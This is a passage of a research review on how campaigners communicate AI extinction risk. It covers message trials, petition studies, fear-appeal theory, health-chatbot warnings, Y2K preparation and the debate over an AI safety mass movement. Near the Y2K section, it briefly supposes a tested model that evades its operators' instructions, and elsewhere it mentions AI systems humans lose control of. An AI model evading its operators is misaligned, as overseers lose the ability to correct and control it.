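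Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and the team's focus groups gave a reason to doubt the prediction about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### A trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms came top of the resulting index with a score of 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. (The index compares harms, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.)

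None of the 18 messages in the American study was about environmental harm, so it could not have come first there. Jobs came first in that study but scored only 58 in Britain. Differences between the countries may explain some of this gap, since many Americans were worried about the cost of living, but the focus groups suggest another explanation. People can find a message about jobs compelling and still see no political action to take, whereas residents who oppose a data centre can go to a planning meeting.

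Extinction did worst in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so its low position is more convincing than the order of the subjects above it.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that affected someone they felt responsible for. The researchers chose which text people read but could not control how they felt about it, so people who were already inclined to act may have become angry more easily. In that case, making an audience angrier would prompt less action than the finding suggests.

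### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Neither ranking shows whether campaigns on extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing, a common complaint about them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British, between February and June 2024.

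Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different subjects but similar writing.

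The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So people do not simply reject the message, even if they prefer other messages.

The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered people's estimates of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi found no clear effect on how serious or likely people thought immediate harms were. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few stray results are unsurprising.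 They found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, and people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Critics can fairly reply that they were mainly worried about institutions. A parliamentary committee that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, whatever voters think of either issue. A study using five headlines and a questionnaire can't test that, or show how years of such coverage would affect readers.

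### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves seems unrealistic. They also struggle to engage with a danger unrelated to their own lives. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and concede that nobody has shown directly that the ideas apply to AI.

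The Nuclear Freeze campaign is evidence against the first explanation. In the early 1980s, doctors toured the United States describing what a bomb would do to a city, and support for the Freeze grew. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience. Every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities. This answer is reasonable, but it relies mostly on the third explanation. If people reject messages simply because they are about death, pictures of Hiroshima should have made the doctors' talks less effective.

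The researchers also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This fits the idea that people respond to stories they can imagine happening to their own family. But journalists covering the lawsuit were also writing about regulation, so some people may only have been looking up what they had just read. The researchers call the search data illustrative.

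They conclude that campaigns should begin with concerns about jobs and children, then link them to broader safeguards. Other campaigners dispute this strategy. Their findings are about the general public. Politicians may react differently, since more than 100 in Britain signed a ControlAI statement that used the word "extinction".

### An hour with the argument

In ControlAI's briefings, politicians have time to raise objections. Members of the public had a similar chance at an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

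*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey results from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. For the main question, they estimated before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

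Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better, but two people are too few to tell whether that explanation is right.

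The study had no control group, and its authors were the event's speaker and moderator. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their typical estimate was already around 50% before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, although they were not told to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them. Some who answered the second survey may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, even though their answers were anonymous.

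People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 points among newcomers, the largest rise. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But Collins and Evans warned that a clear explanation can give people a false sense of understanding, which could equally account for the rise. The survey did not test what people had learned, so its results fit either explanation.

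Even so, the extinction argument may work better in an hour's discussion than in a single line on a screen, because a speaker can explain why a machine would act against its makers. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an event like this one or a talk on another subject, then track what they did in the following weeks.

### What people say and what they do

Campaigners usually care more about whether people act than about what they tell researchers. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and offered them a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI and automation, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but about 3% did.

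The design probably made the gap larger. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people had to answer more questions, then leave the survey and add their name on a public website. A campaigner with a clipboard would lose fewer people. Still, when a poll reports that 43% of the public "would sign" something, the share who actually sign is likely to be much lower.

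The petition's content mattered too. Among people who had read no political statement, 17% had intended to sign the pessimistic petition and 16% the balanced one, which asked politicians both to promote the technology and to protect workers. But the balanced petition received 52% of the actual signatures, compared with 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. Some people who sounded pessimistic in the survey seem not to have wanted to sign a pessimistic petition publicly.

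Battiston and colleagues also wanted to know why politicians had said so little about AI. They claim in their paper's subtitle that "politicizing" AI makes people less likely to mobilise. In the experiment, they politicised AI by having participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The optimist promised to promote AI and automation, the pessimist to protect workers from them, and the balanced politician to do some of each. A control group read no statement.

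In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the balanced one lowered it by 3.5 points and the optimistic one by 3.

For lay advocacy groups, the subtitle is therefore misleading. The statement most like their own message neither put people off signing nor encouraged them to. Because the politician was fictitious, the experiment can't show what would happen if one real party adopted AI safety and the other attacked it, which is probably the kind of politicisation campaigners fear most.

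The effects were also small and brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. A campaign that relies on one speech or leaflet will probably have similarly small and brief effects. The researchers also could not link the signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so they know only how the statements changed people's intentions.

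The participants also knew little about the technology. When asked which of three descriptions explained how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, although they could earn money for the right answer. Random guessing would have produced about 33%. The pessimistic statement still made participants more likely to want government action, so people evidently can form a view on policy without understanding the technology.

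Social Change Lab's trial had a much better result, with more than a quarter of participants signing a real petition for AI regulation. The trial took place in a different country more than a year after the other study, its participants had just read about a particular harm, and its petition may have been easier to sign. Together, the two studies give a campaign only a very rough idea of how many signatures to expect.

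People may also misjudge which message would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate messages in Facebook advertisements that reached 350,000 people. In a survey, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but the advertisements that got the strongest response urged people to act and showed them the effects of climate change. Clicking on an advertisement takes little effort, but it is an action rather than a prediction. If people misjudge AI messages in the same way, a ranking like Trippenbach's may reflect which messages people approve of more than which ones work.

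### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Campaigns on extinction depend heavily on AI scientists, whom the public trusts less than other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. They asked whether people thought each group was credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes and beneficial to society. AI scientists had the worst overall rating of the three, mainly because people thought their work was having unintended consequences.

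This could hurt or help a scientist who warns about AI. An audience may group Hinton and Bengio with the engineers who release chatbots, and blame them for building the technology. But a scientist who says that AI may have unintended consequences is telling most Americans what they already think. Eom and colleagues found that about 70% expect the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. The category "AI scientists" covers both the builders and the critics, so we can't tell from the ratings which reaction is more common.

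Walter and colleagues found that political ideology predicted people's views of AI science much less strongly than their views of climate science. An AI researcher starts with less trust than a climate scientist, but is therefore less likely to be distrusted by half the audience because of their politics.

Scientists often fear that they will lose that trust if they campaign. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did not hurt him, so people seem to have objected to the nuclear policy rather than to advocacy itself. A computer scientist might likewise keep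 their credibility when supporting safety tests but lose some when demanding a ban on superintelligence, though this is a guess from a single study of a different subject.

*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) found that warning about a politically contested risk can change how people see scientists' politics and credibility. AI is less contested between the American parties than climate change is, so the risk to scientists' reputations from speaking out about it may be fairly low for now. That risk could rise if one party adopts the issue.

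According to the same study, Americans generally think well of science but struggle to name a living scientist. Most people who receive a leaflet saying Yoshua Bengio is worried won't know who he is, so they have to rely on the leaflet's description of him. García Martínez had to explain who Hinton was even to members of Parliament.

Parents and priests don't need an introduction in their own communities. The best-known argument for using local messengers comes from studies of American elections in the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced mainly by conversations with opinion leaders they knew. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much authority they thought science should have. Among those who gave it the least, 53% thought AI posed a high risk to society, compared with 48% of those who gave it the most. So the people least inclined to defer to scientists were at least as worried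 about AI, and a lay messenger might reach them more easily than a professor.

Some campaigners suspect that women pay less attention to warnings about AI because most of the well-known messengers are men. But women were no less worried than men in the Wisconsin survey, where 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI posed a high risk to society. Having mostly male messengers could still make women less likely to join a campaign, which the survey did not cover.

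To compare messengers properly, researchers would have to give everyone the same message and randomly vary whether it came from a parent, a member of the clergy or an AI researcher. The main experiments on AI messages varied the wording instead. Battiston and colleagues attributed every statement to a politician, and Hoes and Gilardi wrote every headline in the style of one newspaper. The case for lay messengers on AI therefore depends mostly on research about elections and on the experience of campaigns such as Megan Garcia's. Senators listened to Garcia, but she had specialists beside her, and researchers could not randomly assign a story like hers.

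### Since the autumn of 2026

These experiments took place between February 2024 and March 2026, before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the risk of extinction to a much wider audience. The findings are already out of date in at least one respect. Battiston and colleagues tried to explain why politicians avoided AI, but members of the British Parliament and the US Congress have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

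It is harder to tell whether the public's priorities have changed. In June 2026 King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reported a survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% of whom deliberately limited how much they used AI. Their main reasons were privacy and security, which are much closer to daily life than extinction. PauseAI's protests have grown. About 300 people attended its London protest in February, and Mills put turnout at its 21 November rally at around 1,000. But rallies attract people who are already convinced, so turnout could grow without any change in what most voters care about.

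Some evidence suggests that the news can change which messages work. Social Change Lab's trial coincided with a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images. In the week when coverage was heaviest, many more participants wrote angrily about children's safety. Extinction has been prominent in the news since September, which could have had a similar effect on the extinction message. But nobody has yet experienced a loss of control, so if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about the need for a personal connection, the message may have gained attention without becoming much better at moving people to act.

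Repeating the American ranking would show whether extinction has moved up the list, but not whether people have become more ready to act on AI in general, because the scores would stay the same if all 18 messages had become more persuasive by the same amount. To measure that, researchers would need a control group and a real petition.

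## Which precautions can communicators recommend, and do people take them?

People who believe a warning about AI will want to know what they can do, which depends on the danger. A family can protect itself against a cloned voice, and a school or a union can set rules for using AI, but only a government can make a company test a model before releasing it.

### Households, communities and governments

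Families can agree on a code word and ask for it when a caller claiming to be a relative urgently requests money. A scammer can use software to copy a daughter's voice from a recording, but won't know the word. This precaution is free, and a church or a pensioners' club can explain it in a minute.

Limiting a child's use of companion chatbots takes more effort. Common Sense Media relays psychiatrists' advice to keep children off them for now, but it tested how the chatbots behave. To learn whether the advice protects children, researchers would have to compare families who received it with families who did not. The limits "Jane Doe" set did not protect her son, though one case is weak evidence of how well such limits usually work.

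Volunteers can hold community talks like those Humans in Control planned for American towns. The closest evidence of the effect of such talks is a survey at Nate Soares's Harvard event, which found a change in belief but did not track what people did afterwards. Workplace rules are easier to check because they are in writing. A Hollywood writer, for example, can tell when a studio breaks its agreement on AI.

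Governments can require tests, make companies report serious incidents or order a pause, while lay groups can only press for these measures. California's SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, makes the largest AI developers report critical safety incidents to the state. Adam's Law, which Common Sense supported, requires risk assessments of new companion chatbots, but it is too recent to tell how well it works.

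### Why a warning needs a feasible action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others make people reject the advice. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applies the model to public warnings and describes two judgements that people make when they hear one.

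People first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If they think it is trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because most thought their own home was probably fine. Those who thought their home had a serious problem were more inclined to test.

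In Witte's model, people who feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on what they already believe. As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger, for instance by using condoms to avoid HIV. Once the threat seems greater, a shift Witte calls the critical point, they try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them. The threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their fear.

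After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radiation. Witte thinks the reassurance failed because officials talked about the threat when people wanted to know what to do.

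She also tried to turn the critical point into a number. A questionnaire measures a person's sense of threat and efficacy, and the researcher subtracts one from the other:

discriminating value = efficacy score − threat score

In Witte's example, someone who scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy gets −15, which predicts avoidance or denial. Someone with the same threat score and 23 for efficacy gets +1, which predicts action. But she first standardised both scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This weakens the idea of a critical point, because zero then marks the average member of the group. If everyone in a town thought nothing could be done, about half of them could still get a positive value. In her two pilot studies, students read messages about AIDS. The value split the 40 students in one study into groups of 20 and 19, and the 146 in the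 other into groups of 78 and 67. Witte described the results as preliminary.

In this model, Witte lists angry protest, along with denying the danger and ignoring it, among the ways that people living beside a nuclear reactor might control their fear. This makes sense for AIDS, because getting angry at a leaflet doesn't protect anyone. But residents can't make a reactor safe themselves, and protesting may be the most useful thing they can do about it. Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action on AI, so campaigns may need a reaction that Witte would count as a failure.

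### How much difference does efficacy make?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants in all. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. Fear appeals had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which means the average person who saw one was more willing to follow the advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

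| Type of fear appeal | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Contains no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends something people must repeat | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had twice the effect of those without one, which is consistent with Witte's model. Under that model, frightening people without offering a remedy should also backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals did so. Messages without an efficacy statement still worked, possibly because people often know the remedy already. Someone reading a frightening leaflet about tetanus, for example, has probably heard of the vaccine.

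Household advice on AI includes both single and repeated actions. A family agrees on a code word once, whereas parents who limit a child's chatbot use have to enforce the limit every day. If the same pattern holds for AI, more people will follow the advice about code words than the advice about limits. However, the pattern comes from a non-experimental comparison of vaccination studies with exercise studies, and the two sets may have differed in other ways.

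Making a message more frightening seems to help only up to a point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05).

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as having an efficacy statement if it said either that the action works or that people can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). However, only one of the 84 papers varied the two kinds of statement separately, so telling people that they can act may matter more than these results suggest. Bigsby and Albarracín advise communicators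 to always say that the recommended action works.

Most of this research is about health, and much of it measured attitudes and intentions. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found 54 articles, but only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake. Bigsby and Albarracín's 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics, which are closer to AI, had an average effect of only 0.06.

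### What can a warning about extinction recommend?

No household precaution, such as agreeing on a code word or keeping children off chatbots, would protect anyone from an AI system that humans had lost control of. Campaigners can recommend only political actions, like signing a petition or writing to a representative.

A message about extinction can therefore fail at either of Witte's two steps. Readers may treat extinction like radon, as something that won't affect them. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, about twice as many Americans rated AI a high risk to society as to themselves. Readers who do feel threatened may conclude that nothing they do would matter, and stop thinking about it. That could be part of why extinction came last in the rankings of messages, though the rankings did not test this explanation.

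Efficacy would also help to explain why politicians responded better than the public. Leticia García Martínez had an answer for the politician who asked her what he could do. He could sign a statement, ask a minister a question or vote for a bill, whereas a member of the public can only try to persuade a politician to act.

Self-efficacy, people's belief that they can take the action, is easy to establish because an online tool lets them email their representative in a couple of minutes. Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that campaigners should devote more of the message to explaining why the email would work. That explanation has to be true, and the record is mixed. ControlAI's British supporters gained about one signature per thousand emails at best, but PauseAI UK's volunteers helped to collect many more names for the Google DeepMind letter. A leaflet that mentions the letter gives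 people a concrete reason to write, provided it doesn't imply that its signatories supported a ban.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that readers who can't change jobs should take political action. He works for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. He suggests seven projects, including talking candidly to friends and family, posting about AI on social media and contacting elected representatives, and tells readers to "pick one and start this week".

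His argument for response efficacy is that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster that people warned them about. He also thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence if it wanted to, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from a handful of factories. If China kept going, he thinks the United States could try to get it to stop with evidence, concessions or threats, and use sabotage as a last resort.

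A reader could accept all of this and still do nothing. Wiblin argues that the public's combined effect would be enormous but admits that each person's is modest, and a reader decides only whether to send one email. Someone who doubts that Washington could restrain Beijing has another reason to think the email pointless. Talking to friends partly avoids this problem because people can see whether a friend has become interested. Posting on social media is a harder request because Wiblin wants people to do it repeatedly and concedes that it can be tedious, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found weaker effects for repeated actions.

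### Warnings about health chatbots

To take precautions against bad medical advice from a chatbot, people have to know when to be careful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings help. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either AI's risks in general or its risks in health, and some sets also explained how chatbots produce answers. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

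Reading the cards lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.73 among people who had read cards and 3.13 among those who had not (*d* = −0.45). The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how chatbots work had no clear additional effect.

But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot than the disclaimer group. Their averages were 3.85 and 3.97, a difference that could easily be chance. Many wrote that they should check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One participant thought the warnings made a chatbot seem useless unless people had "a structured way of using it".

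This is roughly what Witte's model predicts, because the cards described dangers without giving instructions. The experiment can't show whether instructions would have helped. A patients' group could test this by adding a specific rule to the cards, such as asking a pharmacist before acting on anything a chatbot says about a dose.

In the disclaimer group, people who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought the least-informed participants closer to the better-informed ones, which is probably good even though it lowered their confidence. Better-informed participants were more confident if they had read the cards. The researchers measured knowledge with only two questions and confidence with one, and they did not check whether the cards improved anyone's decisions.

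People who had read the warning cards became less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for questions about illness or help living with a condition. They still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship, whichever cards they had read. Although the participants were adults, this is discouraging for parents' groups, which worry most about companionship.

### Preparing for the year 2000

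Many older computer systems stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. People feared power cuts, closed banks and medical equipment failures (Michigan Public, 2024). In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett complained to President Clinton about a lack of national leadership on the problem, according to a U.S. Senate committee's history. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with John Koskinen as chairman.

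Programmers had to fix the Y2K bug, but volunteers organised much of the preparation in neighbourhoods. Paloma O'Riley, a computer specialist, helped to start the Cassandra Project, whose website carried a directory of local groups and her advice on preparing a home. The magazine Utne Reader published a citizens' guide that drew on her advice. The magazine's *Y2K Afterword* told people to prepare their homes, then join or start a neighbourhood group, then press officials to publish their contingency plans. It quoted O'Riley's view that "the best security you have is a prepared neighbor".

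Households received specific advice about Y2K. The Christian Science Monitor's *Communities prepare for Y2K* reported in January 1999 on an organiser who told people to treat the problem as "a technical storm" and store food, water and supplies for a couple of weeks. She referred them to Red Cross and federal emergency agency guidelines for details, so volunteers were passing on advice that specialists had written for other disasters. A mother in Massachusetts who taught schoolchildren about the problem told them they might lose power, and that they could help by carrying water, gathering wood or looking after younger children. She gave them a task along with the warning, much as Witte recommends.

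Local groups also worked with their councils. According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, which promoted community preparation, a few residents of Oakland, California, started a group in November 1998 that held public meetings, encouraged neighbourhoods to organise and tried to bring charities and local government together. The institute also warned, in *Favorite Y2K-breakthrough sites*, that some "community" websites belonged to survivalists. Volunteers in Sonoma County wanted to distance themselves from survivalists. One told the Bohemian, a local newspaper, "Nobody knows. So the most prudent thing is to prepare ourselves."

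Officials had to get people to prepare for Y2K without starting a run on banks and supermarkets. Los Angeles set aside $100,000 for a public relations firm to plan a campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Now for Another Daunting Y2K Task*. Koskinen's council ran a telephone information line that had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April 1999. The next month it issued a press release, *Will Your Community Be Ready for the Year 2000?* The council also encouraged towns to hold "Community Conversations", public meetings where power companies, banks and other services reported on their repairs and residents could ask questions. Koskinen thought the greatest risks within the country were local, and people could not learn from a national announcement whether their own water company was ready.

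Organisers liked these meetings but were frustrated by some of the council's other statements. They hoped residents and local government could together press utilities for what the Co-Intelligence Institute called "real, useful data". In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that the national power, telephone, banking and transport systems would cope, but that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Saying which systems were ready made the reassurance more credible, and admitting that others were not gave people a reason to keep some supplies.

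### Had the precautions been necessary?

Very little went wrong on 1 January. Koskinen said later that month that the costly repairs had prevented massive disruption, according to the U.S. State Department's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). The Senate's special committee agreed in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Others remember Y2K as a false alarm. Michigan Public's retrospective concluded that the problem "didn't live up to the hype". In Columbia Engineering's *y2k oral history*, an engineer who had led his company's software upgrade work recalled "gloom and doom" advertisements from firms trying to profit from the hysteria.

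The quiet New Year in 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs had worked or that there had been little danger to begin with. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent much less and had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers and could use fixes that others had already paid for. The dispute couldn't be settled because nobody could rerun the date change without the repairs.

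It helps to judge the repairs and the stored food separately. Programmers could find out whether a system needed repair by setting its clock forward, but families could not test whether they would need tinned food and bottled water, and in the end they did not. Utne Reader's *Individual Preparation for Y2K* had argued beforehand that supplies were like fire insurance, which people buy without proof that their house will burn down. By that reasoning, buying supplies was not a mistake just because they went unused. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and there was no comparable record for a one-time event like Y2K, so nobody could say how much preparation was sensible.

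Some organisers defended the work on other grounds. Shaunti Feldhahn, who had urged churches to form networks to help their communities, told Christianity Today that some churches might have started charitable work for the first time because of it. Buying things that are useful anyway is a good way to limit the money wasted on a false alarm, though this reasoning can't justify every expense.

Precautions against losing control of AI could lead to the same argument, but with no fixed date for it. If governments paused development and no disaster followed, supporters would credit the pause and opponents would say there had never been any danger. Testing and incident reporting are easier to defend afterwards because they leave records. A tester who finds that a model evades its operators' instructions, and then shows that a change stopped it, has evidence similar to the programmer's.

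## What happens to an expert message when a mass campaign carries it?

Some campaigners think governments will not make AI companies test their models or pause until enough voters demand it. To reach those voters, experts have to let coalitions, video makers and local protesters spread their warning, and these groups have their own audiences and their own reasons to care about AI. Since 2025, people who worry about AI safety have argued about whether gaining extra supporters is worth losing control of the message.

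### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, set out the objections in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that a movement needs a message simple enough for many people to repeat, and that the reasoning about loss of control is too complicated for that. Organisers would therefore recruit people through existing worries about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Those worries have more obvious remedies, and he expects them to take over the movement.

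He also thinks nobody knows enough yet about which policies would work. A movement that had formed around a limit on training runs above 10^25 operations, for example, would now be defending an unworkable rule. Experts can change their advice, but members of a movement often treat a new demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can measure the risk of extinction that way.

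Leicht also worries about credibility. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. PauseAI counts this among its successes because its volunteers had contacted senators. Leicht thinks their contribution was tiny compared with a campaign led by Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. He also thinks senators listened because the opposition looked genuine. If donors had visibly organised it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which can credibly speak for young people, to one broad movement.

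### The case for one

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* presents the other side, drawing mainly on Social Change Lab and PauseAI US. They first argue that gains won through private influence are fragile. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included transparency rules, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Meanwhile, investors and AI executives had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections).

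Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab also thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. She notes that members of the climate movement use very different tactics but agree on limiting warming, and she is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a single goal. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US answers the fear of a takeover by other causes by saying that his group accepts people whatever worries them about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions.

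Some specialists have similar complaints about their own field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that 17 prominent AI safety experts, surveyed on what the field was getting wrong, mainly said that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. The progressive organiser Alex McCoy adds that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety groups take part, and that the organised groups that do take part will shape the result.

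Leicht has been right about technical thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A law with its threshold at that level would not have covered them. But the plainer demand to slow down has stayed relevant. PauseAI has made it since 2023 without having to change it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though this is far short of the treaty PauseAI wants.

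Leicht also seems to have underestimated how widely a warning about extinction could spread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that it had reached mainstream debate by September 2026. However, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the behaviour of recent AI systems probably did more to spread it than any movement did. The claim that insider gains are fragile is also only partly right, since Britain's AI Security Institute, which insiders helped to build, was still testing the newest models in December 2026.

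### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political, community and other leaders met in secret at a New Orleans hotel to agree on a statement about AI that the left and the right could both sign (Nguyen, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). Participants had drafted the statement at several workshops before gathering to ratify it, and they finalised the text afterwards (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). The Future of Life Institute announced the statement on 4 March.

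The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Megan Garcia also signed, along with PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode. The length of the full list is a poor guide to the coalition's size, because it includes many small businesses and names several organisations twice.

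*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five groups. Seven are about keeping humans in charge, and one of these would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The others cover monopolies, children, privacy, liberty and companies' liability. The declaration includes a defence of family and faith communities that could appeal to religious conservatives, and opposition to corporate bailouts that could appeal to progressives. The word "extinction" does not appear, and neither do data centres, energy or copyright, although some signatories campaign on them.

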